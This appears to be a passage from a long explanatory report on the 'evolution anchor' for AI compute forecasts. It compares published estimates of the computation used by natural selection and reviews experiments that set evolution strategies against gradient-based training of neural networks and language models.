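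Ahuja and Schmidt point out that simulating a process may also take more energy than the process itself, so the Earth's energy budget does not limit how much energy a simulation of evolution would need. Erdil's bound is useful if engineers need only match the computation in nature, but of little use if they must copy nature in detail.

### Replacing Landauer's limit with a human

Ahuja and Schmidt thought they could tighten Erdil's bound by using the efficiency of human beings instead of a theoretical minimum. *Thermodynamic approaches to calculating the compute cost of evolution*, the spreadsheet that accompanies their report, divides the energy in the system by the energy needed for one FLOP. They calculated the energy per FLOP in two ways. Their brain energy approach counts only the brain's power, which at 20 watts and 10^15 FLOP/s gives 2 × 10^-14 joules per FLOP. Their caloric approach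 counts all the energy in a person's food. A diet of 2,000 kilocalories a day supplies about 100 watts, so each FLOP then takes five times as much energy.

Ahuja and Schmidt get an upper bound of 2 × 10^40 FLOP from the caloric approach and 6 × 10^40 from the brain energy approach, both slightly below Cotra's figure. The brain's efficiency alone does not explain these results. The Earth receives about 4 × 10^33 joules of sunlight in a billion years, which at 2 × 10^-14 joules per FLOP is enough for 2 × 10^47 FLOP, about three million times the brain energy estimate. Ahuja and Schmidt mention that about 23% of sunlight reflects back into space and that the atmosphere absorbs another 29%, but this would only halve the figure. Either they counted a very small part of the energy, or they used a much lower value for the brain's FLOP/s.

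It would be reasonable to count only a small part of the sunlight. If plants capture a thousandth of it, animals eat a tenth of what plants capture, and nervous systems use a hundredth of what animals eat, then nervous systems run on a millionth of the sunlight. At the human brain's efficiency, they would perform 2 × 10^41 FLOP in a billion years. This is close to Cotra's total, although the calculation does not count worms. But all three fractions are round guesses, and if each is off by a factor of ten, the result could be off by a factor of a thousand.

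A smaller energy budget also weakens the case for calling the result an upper bound. Ahuja and Schmidt argue that a human gets more computation out of a joule than the Earth does on average. This is hard to doubt when all sunlight is counted, since most of it only warms air, water and rock. But once they leave out most of that energy, the comparison has to hold for the rest. If the rest is what animals use in their nervous systems, human brains would have to be at least as efficient as the brains of flies and worms, which is much less obvious.

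The brain's FLOP/s is also uncertain. Ahuja and Schmidt note that estimates in Carlsmith's report run from 10^12 to 7 × 10^21. If the brain performs 10^12 FLOP/s on its 20 watts, each FLOP uses a thousand times more energy and the total is a thousand times smaller. At the high end, the total is seven million times larger. Cotra's worm count does not use the human figure directly, but she set the computation per worm synapse on a similar scale, so the two methods are less independent than they appear.

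Ahuja and Schmidt also give best guesses, which are much lower than their upper bounds, at 1.8 × 10^37 FLOP for the caloric approach and 8.7 × 10^37 for the brain energy approach. Their best guess using Landauer's principle is 6 × 10^41. These best guesses differ by more than four orders of magnitude, although all three are based on the sunlight Earth receives. Ahuja and Schmidt posted the work during Draft Amnesty Week, an Effective Altruism Forum event that encourages people to share unfinished writing, and warned that it might not be fully fact-checked. Their numbers are better evidence that a different method can produce an estimate near Cotra's than that 2 × 10^40 should replace 10^41.

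### Neurons or genomes

Natural selection changes genomes, not the connections in any particular animal's brain, and whatever an animal learns dies with it unless others copy it. It may therefore seem odd to measure evolution's computation by the activity of neurons.

The reason is that neural activity is part of how evolution tests a genome. Suppose a worm lives for a million seconds, or about twelve days. At Cotra's rate, its nervous system performs 10^10 FLOP in that time, so her total corresponds to about 10^31 worm lives. Each life tests one genome, and the result that matters for selection is the number of offspring the worm leaves. The worm's genome has about 10^8 letters. If copying a letter counts as one operation, producing the genome takes only a hundredth as much computation as testing it. The difference is far greater for a human, whose genome has 3 × 10^9 letters and whose brain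 performs 10^24 FLOP over 32 years. An engineer who can treat the genome as a compact recipe for a brain will therefore use nearly all the computation on the brain, as Shulman and Bostrom assumed.

The comparison changes if one counts everything that happens to DNA in nature. A worm has about a thousand body cells, each with its own copy of the genome, so its body copies about 10^11 letters, ten times the number of operations in its nervous system. Prokaryotes have no neurons, but their DNA copying would far exceed both figures. If 5 × 10^30 of them each copied three million letters once a year for 600 million years, they would copy about 10^46 letters. Most of this copying has nothing to do with intelligence, but some of what it produced, such as the machinery that reads genes and builds bodies, was necessary for brains to evolve.

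Counting all of life, rather than only neurons, would greatly raise the total. According to the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre for complex systems, the biosphere performs orders of magnitude more computation per joule of sunlight than current supercomputers perform per joule of electricity. Neurons alone can't account for this, because Cotra's estimate of 10^25 FLOP/s, divided by the Earth's energy supply, is only about 10^8 FLOP per joule, while the best supercomputers perform more than 10^10. To exceed supercomputers by two orders of magnitude, the biosphere would have to perform at least 10^29 operations per second, which is ten thousand times Cotra's figure, and nearly all of them would be molecular activity inside cells.

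Ahuja and Schmidt were unsure what to count as computation. Neural activity is clearly information processing, but they wondered whether decay, extinction or the loss of a gene from a population should count as well. They also doubted that FLOP is a suitable unit for any of these processes. For an extreme estimate, they cite a blogger who argues that a true upper bound requires simulating molecules, because DNA is what actually changes. Simulating the whole environment this way would take about 10^60 FLOP.

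Which computation to count depends on what engineers have to redo. If they can skip the evolution of cells and specify a network directly instead of growing it from an egg, then neural activity is the right thing to count, and even that may overestimate the computation they need. Shulman and Bostrom think that a good test of an organism's competence could take far fewer operations than simulating its brain throughout its natural life. But if the way genomes build brains turns out to be essential, and nobody finds a shortcut for it, then the neural total leaves out most of the computation. Cotra raised this doubt about DNA herself, and it matters most for the tiny animals that account for nearly all of her estimate.

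### The estimates compared

The totals for simple neuron models, Cotra's count and the sunlight calculation with guessed fractions all fall between 10^41 and 10^43 FLOP. They assume either that a neuron does the equivalent of one to a few dozen operations per second, or that brains get about 10^15 FLOP/s out of 20 watts. If a neuron does the equivalent of a thousand operations per second, Shulman and Bostrom's count gives 3 × 10^44 FLOP. Erdil's 10^45 is therefore a better ceiling than Cotra's 10^41 for anyone who wants to allow for an error of this size, even before correcting for the possibility that human evolution was lucky.

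| Estimate | What it counts | Result in FLOP | Weakest input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | The activity of 10^21 worm-sized nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | Operations per worm |
| Shulman and Bostrom | The cost of simulating 10^25 neurons for a billion years | 3 × 10^38 to 3 × 10^51 as published; 3 × 10^41 at the low end from their own inputs | Detail of the neuron model |
| Erdil | The computation that the Earth's energy could support, after four reductions | 10^45 | Share of the energy that went into evolution |
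| Ahuja and Schmidt, caloric approach | The Earth's energy, converted at the efficiency of the human body | Upper bound 2 × 10^40; best guess 2 × 10^37 | How much of the energy to include |
| Ahuja and Schmidt, brain energy approach | The Earth's energy, converted at the efficiency of the human brain | Upper bound 6 × 10^40; best guess 9 × 10^37 | FLOP/s of the human brain |

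## Why gradient learning can be faster than natural selection

The main reason to think engineers need no more computation than natural selection did is that gradient descent can extract much more information from each operation. But natural selection had advantages that a training run lacks. It also solved a different problem, because it found a learning system, while gradient descent trains one that people have already designed.

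### How much a population learns in a generation

Information theory measures learning in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Suppose each pair of parents has four children and two survive to breed. Even if every death depended on a single trait, the favoured variant could at most double its share of the population, a gain of one bit. If each pair has sixteen children and two survive, the share can grow eightfold, a gain of three bits.

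Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, defends a general limit of this kind, which he first derived in 1995. If each pair has N offspring on average, the species gains at most about log₂(N/2) bits per generation in the long run, whether or not it reproduces sexually. He concedes that his proof is not rigorous.

Actual gains are usually smaller, because many deaths are accidents. In the earlier example of moths on soot-blackened trees, dark moths went from one in a thousand to 93% of the population in a hundred generations. That is nearly ten doublings, or a tenth of a bit per generation. If the birds had eaten pale moths faster, the change would have taken fewer generations but about as many deaths. The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane showed that the number of selective deaths needed for an allele (one version of a gene) to spread through the whole population does not depend on how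 strong the selection is. According to *The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* (2011), Motoo Kimura then pointed out that this number is exactly the information the population gains.

The physicist David MacKay got a much higher figure for species that reproduce sexually. In his 1999 model, which Worden describes to criticise it, a genome has G sites, each either good or bad, and an individual's fitness is the number of good sites. The population doubles each generation, and the fitter half survives to breed. If only mutation produces variation, the population gains up to about one good site per generation. With sex, it gains on the order of √G good sites per generation.

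For example, let G be 100 million, Worden's rough figure for the human genome in bits, and let the first genomes be random. On average, half the sites are good, and the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals differ, is √G/2, or 5,000 sites. The fitter half of a bell curve averages 0.8 standard deviations above the mean, so the survivors average about 4,000 more good sites than the whole population. Selection can gain this much in one round because it raises the odds that a site is good at every site at once, though only from 50% to 50.004%.

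An asexual population could gain as much in the first generation. But after a few dozen generations, everyone would descend from the same founder, one of the best, so the original variation would be gone and progress would depend on new mutations. Sex keeps the population varied by combining the good sites of different individuals in new ways. In this model, a large sexual population approaches a perfect genome in about 25,000 generations, while an asexual one needs at least 50 million. More generally, *Information Geometry 16* gives a theorem that the square of the rate at which a population learns equals the variance of its fitness, so a population of equally fit individuals learns nothing.

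Worden rejects MacKay's result because it treats fitness as a sum of independent contributions. How a protein folds depends on its whole sequence, and a chain of chemical reactions fails if one of its enzymes fails, so he thinks fitness is at least a product of many factors. But a product alone would not undermine the model, because MacKay's selection uses only the ranking of individuals, and a product of positive factors gives the same ranking as the sum of their logarithms. A more serious problem arises when a change that helps in one genome is harmful in another.

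*How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* (Peck and Waxman, 2025) shows how much interactions between sites in a genome can matter. In its NK model, a population accepts one beneficial mutation after another until no single change would help. In a genome with 5 million sites and no interactions, evolution changes about 75% of a random starting sequence and reaches the best possible genome. If every site interacts with every other, evolution stops after about ln(3 × 5,000,000 − 1), or 17, beneficial mutations, which change about one site in 300,000 and leave the rest of the sequence as random as at the start. Real organisms are somewhere between these extremes.

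The limit of about one bit is therefore too strict for some sexual populations. Yudkowsky once used a limit of this kind to argue that natural selection can maintain only a modest amount of information in a genome. In an addendum to *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, he reported that a simulation of a sexual population did not match his result. Watkins also concludes in *Precision of adaptation* that sexual evolution can take in much more information than asexual evolution, but only if the genetic code spreads that information over many sites.

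Worden expects selection to add less than one bit per generation to the design of the human brain, because the total gain is split among the brain, the immune system and every other trait. At 25 years per generation, that is less than 80,000 bits, or ten kilobytes, over the last two million years. MacKay's model would allow thousands of times more. Even so, selection adds information slowly compared with the amount of neural activity in each generation.

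### What a gradient adds

To train a neural network, a computer first runs the model forward on an example and measures its error. It then works backward through the same calculation, using the chain rule of calculus to find how a small change in each parameter would affect the error. This backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, whether the model has a thousand parameters or a billion. Measuring these effects one at a time would instead take a separate run of the model for every parameter.

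A search without gradients can instead change all the parameters at random and see whether the error falls, testing one direction per trial. Suppose a model has 1,000 parameters, each one unit away from its ideal value, and the error is the sum of the squared distances, which is 1,000. The slope for each parameter has a size of 2, so one gradient step of half the slope brings every parameter to its ideal value. A random direction is usually nearly perpendicular to the one that leads to the ideal values, so one trial removes on average only a thousandth of the remaining error, even if the search always moves the best possible distance along it.

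A trial in a random direction removes a fraction of the error equal to the squared cosine of the angle between that direction and the ideal one. With n parameters, the squares of a direction's n components sum to 1, and because the direction is random, each square averages 1/n. Each trial therefore removes 1/n of the remaining error on average, and after m trials the expected error is (1 − 1/n)^m of the original. Reducing the error to 1% takes about 4,600 trials with 1,000 parameters and about 4.6 billion with a billion parameters.

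This example is unusually easy for gradient descent, which needs many more steps when the error is steep in some directions and nearly flat in others. But the comparison is similar on harder problems. In the worst case, a gradient-free search of a smooth problem needs about n times as many steps as gradient descent. Testing many variants at once, as a population does, reduces the time needed but not the computation. Natural selection has a further disadvantage because it does not control the size of its steps and uses only information about which variants did better.

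The slowdown depends on how many directions affect the error, which can be far fewer than the number of parameters. Suppose a model has a billion parameters but its error depends on only 20 combinations of them. Random changes in all the other directions don't affect the error, so each trial removes on average a twentieth of it, and about 90 trials reduce it to 1%. Only experiments can show whether real networks resemble this case.

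Training also gets feedback more often than natural selection does. A worm's life involves 10^10 FLOP, and the only feedback selection gets from it is the number of offspring. Suppose the 10^21 worms alive at a time are divided evenly among a million species. Each species then has 10^15 members, which together perform 10^25 FLOP per generation, about half as much as GPT-4's training run. In that generation, the species gains about one bit of information by Worden's limit, or several thousand bits in MacKay's model.

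A language model with a hundred billion parameters takes roughly 6 × 10^11 operations to learn from one word. Even if the word carries only one bit of information, the model uses at least a billion times less computation per bit than the worms. This comparison is crude, since a bit about English text is not worth the same as a bit about how to build a brain. It also leaves out the fact that a large population finds rare beneficial mutations sooner.

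Gradient learning's advantage shrinks when feedback is rare. If an AI system runs a company for a year and learns only whether the company made a profit, the backward pass can show how to make any of the year's decisions more or less likely, but not which decisions caused the profit. Gradients are also unavailable for many design choices, such as whether to add a memory, because no small change turns a system without a memory into one that has it.

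### Other waste in natural selection

Natural selection also favors intelligence only insofar as it increases reproduction. Shulman and Bostrom point out that better information processing often has drawbacks, such as a higher need for energy or a longer childhood. Suppose a mutation helps a mouse learn where food is, which raises its expected number of offspring by 5%, but the extra brain tissue lowers it by 6%. Selection will remove the mutation. In a place where owls eat most mice within weeks, a mouse has little time to use what it learns, so the benefit is smaller still. Slow progress also compounds, because later improvements that build on a mutation have to wait until it has spread. An engineer could select directly for performance on learning tasks.

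Much of the selection that did occur was for traits other than intelligence. Parasites evolve ways around the immune system, which evolves new defences, and this race can continue indefinitely without making any animal smarter. Neurons keep firing in the meantime, so some of the computation in Cotra's total of 10^41 FLOP accompanied selection for disease resistance. Skipping this race could reduce the computation engineers need. Skipping the early evolution of metabolism would not reduce that total, because although it took an enormous amount of selection, most of it happened before there were neurons.

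Natural selection also keeps no record of its failures. If a tenth of the possible changes to a gene kill the embryo, about a tenth of new mutations in that gene will do so in every generation, however often this has happened before. Shulman and Bostrom add that evolution makes no use of statistical similarities between mutations, whereas an engineer who saw ten similar changes fail would try something else. But this waste may matter less than it seems, because an embryo that dies before it has a working brain adds almost nothing to the total neural computation.

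Evolution can also get stuck at local optima, designs that no small change improves even though a very different design would be better. In giraffes, a nerve that controls the voice box runs from the head down to the chest and back up the neck, a detour of several metres. A shorter route would be better, but small changes have never led to it. An engineer who noticed this kind of problem could temporarily make larger changes, or could set gradually harder tests, rewarding each partial improvement. Gradient descent can get stuck too, but the people supervising it can change the model and start again.

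Long generations also add to the computation natural selection uses. At 10^15 FLOP/s, a human brain performs about 8 × 10^23 FLOP in 25 years. Testing the same brain for an hour would take less than 4 × 10^18 FLOP, which is five orders of magnitude less. But a short test only works for abilities that show within an hour. There may be no good way to find out how well a brain learns over many years without letting it learn for that long.

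Shulman and Bostrom thought that engineers could avoid such inefficiencies relatively easily, though they could not say whether this would save 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. These savings would reduce Cotra's 10^41 FLOP to 10^36, 10^31 or 10^16 FLOP. The middle value equals her median for the short-horizon network, and the lowest is what she thinks a human brain performs in ten seconds. The savings from avoiding different inefficiencies also overlap. For instance, a gradient already steers a search away from many harmful changes, so avoiding them does not count as a separate saving.

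The size of the saving is crucial to Shulman and Bostrom's argument from evolutionary algorithms, because clever search may have to reduce the computation needed by as many as thirty orders of magnitude. A much smaller saving is enough for an upper bound. As in the example of the burglars, an overall saving of even one order of magnitude gives a good chance of success with no more computation than evolution used, provided that human evolution was a typical run.

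### What natural selection had in its favour

Natural selection had resources that an engineer would have to replace, but all these comparisons treat it only as a blind search that an engineer improves on. One resource was the physical world, which tested all 10^21 worms at the same time without anyone having to simulate it. Gradient descent has no comparable access to the world. If a robot learns to catch a ball, the backward pass can go through the robot's network but not through the ball's flight, unless somebody has written or trained a model of that flight.

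Evolution's search also improved over time, partly through sex. *Evolution is dumb and slow right*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of bacteria that take in DNA from other bacteria. This DNA has already worked somewhere, so it is a much better source of variation than random copying errors. The post also argues that larger organisms have evolved barriers against chaotic mutations and more sophisticated ways to introduce new DNA.

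Genomes can also preserve old solutions. Worden imagines moles in which a single gene has switched off the development of eyes while the instructions for building them remain. If their descendants moved back into the light, they could recover eyes within a few generations, far faster than his speed limit allows for a new organ. He therefore applies the limit only to long-term averages. Estimates of evolution's efficiency likewise need not assume that every gain came from testing random changes.

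The way a genome specifies a body also helps natural selection. A human brain has at least 10^14 synapses, but evolution did not set them one by one. Peck and Waxman put the human genome at about 700 megabytes, including at least 7%, or 49 megabytes, where selection removes most changes. A single random mutation in a gene that controls growth can enlarge a whole region of the brain along with its blood supply. Because one mutation can make such a large, coordinated change, natural selection is more like the search in which only a few directions matter. The brain's 10^14 synapses therefore don't imply that gradients are 10^14 times more efficient than evolution.

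### Finding a learner and training one

Natural selection searched for a plan, small enough to fit in a genome, for a brain that learns after birth. In AI, people supply the counterpart of that plan before training starts, by choosing the network's architecture, the measure of error and the rule for updating the parameters. Comparing gradient descent with evolution therefore compares learning in AI (the inner loop) with the search for a learning system in biology (the outer loop).

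If the outer loop has to test M designs, and each test takes C operations, the search takes M × C operations in total. In Cotra's estimate of evolution, M is about 10^31 worm lives and C is about 10^10 FLOP, which gives a total of about 10^41 FLOP. Suppose gradient descent lets a system learn in a thousandth of the operations that an animal uses. Each test might then take 10^7 FLOP, and the whole search 10^38. But M would not change, because learning faster within a test does not reveal which design to test next. A system can therefore have a fast inner loop even if its outer loop is no more efficient than natural selection, or less efficient.

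Steven Byrnes (2021), in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, argues that engineers will take the place of evolution by writing an AGI's code themselves, rather than running the outer loop as an automated search. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means a system that can build up an understanding of almost any subject. In the analogy he prefers, the genome corresponds to a program's code, and learning during a lifetime corresponds to training. He rejects the analogy in which gradient descent corresponds to evolution and will design a general learner whose principles its programmers do not understand.

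Byrnes's main reason is that automated search suits some kinds of program much better than others. It works well for an image classifier, which runs thousands of times a second and needs to capture a vast number of details about how things look. It is much less suited to finding a learning algorithm, which can take weeks to test on a supercomputer but may have principles simple enough for people to work out. As of 2021, he knew of no well-known learning algorithm that an automated search had discovered from scratch. Automated methods had at most adjusted some settings in designs that people had written.

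A system that starts with no knowledge might need weeks or months, perhaps more than a year, to show whether it can learn to understand the world. Suppose a laboratory tests a thousand designs side by side for a year and keeps the best one. Choosing one in a thousand yields about ten bits of information. After thirty years, the laboratory has 300 bits, enough to store a line of about 40 letters. Testing a million designs each year instead of a thousand would only double the total. Byrnes concludes that an outer loop this slow could tune a design made by humans but probably could not invent a new kind of learner. Evolution could work this way because it had hundreds of millions of years.

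He also expects the learner to run inefficiently even after the search has found it. A neural network mostly multiplies matrices, so if the discovered learner needs a memory, the search may have to build one out of matrix multiplications. That could work, but it would be far slower than the memory already on the chip, which programmers who understood the design could use instead. On this view, a learner from a blind search could need orders of magnitude more computation to run than the same learner written by people.

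Researchers can learn much more from a failed test than how the candidate ranked against others. They can look inside a model to see what went wrong, try an idea on a small version before paying for a large one, and borrow from mathematics or neuroscience. A hundred thousand researchers thinking around the clock for thirty years would perform about 10^29 FLOP in their brains, a trillionth of the evolution anchor's 10^41. If they find a suitable learning algorithm, they will have searched far more efficiently than evolution did. But neither this estimate nor the speed of gradient descent shows that they will find one.

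Gradient descent could take over part of the outer loop. A large network trained on tasks that require it to learn something new each time may develop a learning method that nobody designed. Byrnes acknowledged that GPT-3 already did this to a limited extent, because it could pick up information in its early layers and use it in later ones. If such training can produce a learner as capable as a human, the advantage of gradients applies to the search for a learner as well as to its training.

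Byrnes doubted that this would work, for two reasons. The more a network already knows, the less it gains from learning during a task, so training may reward stored knowledge instead of the ability to learn. Evolution avoided this problem because a genome is too small to hold much knowledge of the world. Programmers would also have to solve the same problem twice, since both gradient descent and the learner it produced would need to be able to build an understanding of the world. He thought programmers would be more likely to keep gradient descent running while the system was in use. He said this part of his argument was plausibly the weakest.

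People learn far faster than their genomes change, but such a large difference in speed may also be unusual. Some writers expect gradient descent to produce an inner learner that outpaces it in the same way. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* rejects this inference because the difference in biology has causes specific to evolution. For example, most of what an animal learns is lost when it dies, whereas a trained model keeps what it has learned, and its owners can copy it exactly.

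In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn (2022) lowers Cotra's weight on the evolution anchor from 10% to 3% in his best guess, and to 5% in a separate estimate that allows for considerations outside the model. He argues that gradient descent is much more efficient than evolutionary algorithms, and that machine-learning systems can include a great deal of human knowledge and so skip large parts of evolution. The first argument concerns the inner loop and is open to the objection that evolution performed a different task. The second partly answers that objection, because people have already designed learning algorithms that work and written down much of what they know.

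Neither reason gives a specific number, and Ahuja and Schmidt list Hobbhahn's criticism as lowering the compute estimate by an unquantified amount. Hobbhahn's change also leaves the upper bound the same. He moves probability from evolution's total to smaller amounts of computation, but his weights for the six anchors still add up to 90%, as Cotra's do, which leaves the same 10% for the possibility that the requirement exceeds every anchor.

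## What experiments comparing evolutionary search and gradient learning show

Small-scale experiments can check parts of this reasoning. Simulated selection can build a complex function if simpler ones already increase fitness. Evolutionary methods sometimes match gradient-based ones at improving a language model already trained with gradients, but they need far more computation to train even a small model from scratch. None of these experiments has found a learning system as capable as a brain, as evolution did.

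### Evolving a logic function

Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003), in *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, studied evolution in Avida, a computer world inhabited by small programs that copy themselves. Each of these digital organisms has a genome made of 26 kinds of instruction, and copying errors cause mutations. A world holds 3,600 organisms, so each new organism replaces an existing one. Organisms that perform certain logic functions get more processing time, so they copy themselves faster.

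Organisms could earn this reward by performing any of nine functions. NOT, which turns every 0 into 1 and every 1 into 0, doubled an organism's speed. EQU, which compares two numbers digit by digit and marks where they agree, multiplied it by 32. EQU was the hardest because NAND was the only logic instruction available, and EQU needs at least five NANDs working together with other instructions. The ancestor of each population could copy itself but perform none of these functions.

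| Functions that earned a reward | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| EQU and all but one or two of the others | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| Only EQU | 50 | 0 |

The populations rewarded only for EQU failed to evolve it because selection did not preserve the simpler functions from which organisms in the fully rewarded populations built it. They had more trials, testing an average of 21.5 million genomes each, compared with 12.2 million in the fully rewarded populations. The fully rewarded populations evolved EQU about once for every 27 million genomes tested, and at that rate the others would have evolved it about forty times. No particular simpler function was essential, however, and the successful populations took anywhere from 51 to 721 genetic changes to evolve EQU.

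Some of these changes were harmful when they arose. In the population that Lenski and colleagues examined most closely, one mutation destroyed an organism's ability to perform NAND and cut its fitness by more than half. The next mutation in the same lineage produced EQU, which disappeared when the researchers reversed the harmful mutation. Selection can therefore sometimes get past a point where every small change lowers fitness, as long as the organism with the harmful mutation has offspring before it dies.

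The experiment reran the same evolutionary history fifty times, so it bears directly on whether a comparable search would succeed again. With all nine rewards in place, a rerun had roughly even odds of success. If the unsuccessful populations kept the same chance of success over each further period of equal length, running them four times as long would raise the odds to about 91%. But people chose a series of rewards that leads up to EQU. Experiments in Avida cannot show whether the Earth's environment rewarded a similar series of steps towards human intelligence, or whether our ancestors were lucky to find one.

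The experiment also doesn't compare evolution with gradient learning, since it used no gradient-based method. The closest it came to a comparison with engineering was a program for EQU that the research team wrote by hand in 19 instructions. Writing it took much less work than testing 27 million genomes, although the team knew exactly what they wanted and their program did not have to copy itself. The experiment was also tiny, with a whole run executing about 10^10 instructions, which is about as many operations as Cotra assigns to the life of one worm.

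A rerun of evolution would also have to keep producing new abilities for much longer than Avida did. In the population examined most closely, the winning lineage could perform all nine functions after 306 genetic changes. The remaining 38 changes added no new function because there was none left to reward. Artificial life researchers, who build such simulated worlds, have often seen them produce novelty for a while and then level off. How to achieve continued novelty, which they call open-ended evolution, remains an open problem. If it stays unsolved, a literal rerun could stall at simple behaviour however much computation it had. This matters less to engineers who choose the tasks they train a system on, since they can add harder ones when progress stops.

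### Evolution strategies and reinforcement learning

Most comparisons with gradient learning use evolution strategies, a family of evolutionary algorithms. Modern versions make randomly mutated copies of a model, score them, and move the original towards the mutations that scored well and away from those that scored badly. In the earlier taxi fare example, when the parameter w is 1, mutations of +0.1 and −0.1 give errors of 14.44 and 17.64. The error falls by 3.2 over a distance of 0.2, so the slope is −16, the same as calculus gave. In a large model, each pair of copies gives the slope in only one random direction.

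In *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017) compared evolution strategies with A3C on 51 Atari video games. A3C uses gradients for reinforcement learning, in which a system tries out actions and learns from the rewards. Evolution strategies trained on a billion frames of play and A3C on 320 million, but both used about the same amount of computation, because evolution strategies skip the backward pass and do not need a second network to predict rewards. Evolution strategies did better on 23 games and worse on 28.

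On simulated robots, the results depended on the task. To match the final performance of TRPO, another gradient-based method, evolution strategies needed 7.9 times as much practice to teach a two-legged robot to walk, but only 0.3 times as much to teach a simpler one to swim.

These results show that gradients can have little advantage over evolutionary search in reinforcement learning. But A3C also had to estimate the slope by trial and error, because the backward pass cannot go through a video game. Gradients could have a much larger advantage in tasks like predicting the next word, where the backward pass gives the slope directly.

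Salimans and colleagues also taught a simulated humanoid to walk in 10 minutes on 1,440 processor cores, compared with 11 hours on a machine with 18. The search was much faster, but it used about 240 core-hours instead of 200, and the evolution anchor counts only total computation.

### Fine-tuning language models

In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) tried using mutation to fine-tune seven language models with half a billion to eight billion parameters. For years, researchers had assumed that mutation could not improve models with billions of parameters. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a particular task, in this case Countdown, in which a model has to reach a target number by arithmetic. For example, it can make 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 by computing 100 × (6 + 3) + 50.

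In each generation, the researchers made just 30 mutated copies of the model. They compared evolution strategies with PPO and GRPO, two standard reinforcement-learning methods. GRPO samples several answers to each question and uses gradients to make the better ones more likely. With the same number of scored answers, evolution strategies raised accuracy by an average of 36 percentage points, compared with 18 for PPO and 21 for GRPO.

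*Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (Abdi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), a replication, reported much less favourable results for evolution strategies. It tested the same method on two small models and four tasks, and GRPO did better in seven of the eight combinations, usually by a few percentage points. The two teams' accuracies on Countdown, in per cent, suggest where much of the disagreement comes from.

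| Model | Team | Evolution strategies | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Qiu and colleagues | 37.3 | 14.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Abdi and colleagues | 53.0 | 56.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Qiu and colleagues | 16.8 | 14.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Abdi and colleagues | 15.2 | 37.6 |

The two teams' scores differ far more for GRPO than for evolution strategies, so the original result may be due in large part to a weak version of GRPO. Abdi and colleagues mention differences in implementation, settings and evaluation as possible causes. The methods seem to perform similarly on most of these tasks, with gradients slightly ahead.

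The replication also found that as training on Countdown continued, the model fine-tuned by evolution strategies got about 10% worse at HellaSwag, a test of common sense, while the one trained with GRPO held steady. After 500 rounds, evolution strategies had moved the model's parameters about a thousand times as far as GRPO had. Losing ability in this way would be a serious drawback in training a system that has to keep many abilities at once, but the problem may not be general. When Qiu and colleagues trained a larger model to give shorter answers, evolution strategies changed its behaviour less than GRPO did for a similar reward.

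Surprisingly, 30 copies are enough for billions of parameters. One explanation is that fine-tuning depends on only a few directions of change, as *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) notes in its survey of earlier work. The number of copies needed also depends on the type of reward. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that one earlier team needed only a single pair of mutated copies when the score reflected small improvements, whereas tasks scored only as right or wrong seemed to need about 30. If the population is too small for the reward, almost no pair gives a usable signal and training stalls. The Avida populations rewarded only for EQU had a similar problem.

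Both explanations depend on the model already being fairly good. Gradient descent had trained all of these models on enormous amounts of text before the first mutation, and none of the comparisons counts that computation. Fine-tuning brought out or adjusted abilities that the models mostly already had. The results therefore do not show that selection could have built such a model from random parameters, let alone found its network design.

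### Training from nothing

Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, used an evolution strategy called EGGROLL to train a small language model from scratch to predict text one character at a time. EGGROLL restricts the form of each mutation so that a graphics processor (GPU) can test many mutated copies of a model at once, which made training large models up to a hundred times faster than with ordinary evolution strategies. They trained the small model with between 2 and 1,048,576 copies per step. For comparison, they used gradients to train a Transformer, the usual architecture for language models, with the same number of layers and the same width.

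With the largest population, EGGROLL reached an error of 3.40 bits per byte of text, slightly better than the Transformer's 3.58. But it used about 180 times as many GPU-hours. With that much computation, the gradient-based run could have trained a larger network or used far more text. The two networks also had different designs, and the Transformer learned by a basic form of gradient descent that developers rarely use for language models today.

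The gap in arithmetic is probably larger than the gap in GPU-hours. Each step used 16 stretches of text, so if every copy read one of them, 65,536 copies read each stretch. Gradient descent needs about as much computation per stretch as three readings, so the ratio is roughly 20,000. Small networks leave much of a GPU idle during ordinary training, which could explain why the ratio in hours was so much lower.

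The true factor, whether 180 or 20,000, is larger than the factor of ten that gave the second burglar a 91% chance. This supports the claim that gradients greatly reduce the computation needed to learn within a given network. It does not measure the computation needed to find the network's design, because people supplied the design in both cases.

Sarkar and colleagues also fine-tuned existing models. With the same GPU for the same length of time, EGGROLL reached 35% accuracy on Countdown, compared with 23% for GRPO. This was partly because EGGROLL has no backward pass to store data for, which left enough memory for the GPU to generate 1,024 answers at once instead of 64. That is an advantage for anyone who pays for GPUs by the hour, but the anchor requires a comparison by number of operations, and this one was by GPU time.

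### How closely evolution strategies resemble natural selection

These experiments are weaker evidence about natural selection because evolution strategies differ from it in an important respect. In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) compared each model during training with its 30 mutated copies. On Countdown and a small version of Sudoku, after a certain point in training, practically every copy was worse than the original, yet the original kept improving. The same happened when they trained a 60,000-parameter network from scratch to recognise handwritten digits.

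For example, suppose a model is one unit away from its ideal parameters and its error is the squared distance, which is 1. Each mutation moves a copy three units in a nearly random direction. A copy whose direction leans slightly towards the ideal might have an error of 9.4, and one whose direction leans slightly away from it an error of 10.6. Both are far worse than the original, but the difference between them shows which direction is better. A step of only 0.1 units in the better direction lowers the error from 1 to 0.99. An evolution strategy takes this small step without having tested the resulting model.

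Natural selection cannot do this, because a lineage continues only through organisms that have lived. If every offspring is worse than its parent, the next generation is worse too. Selection also just removes a harmful mutation, whereas an evolution strategy moves the model in the direction opposite to the mutation.

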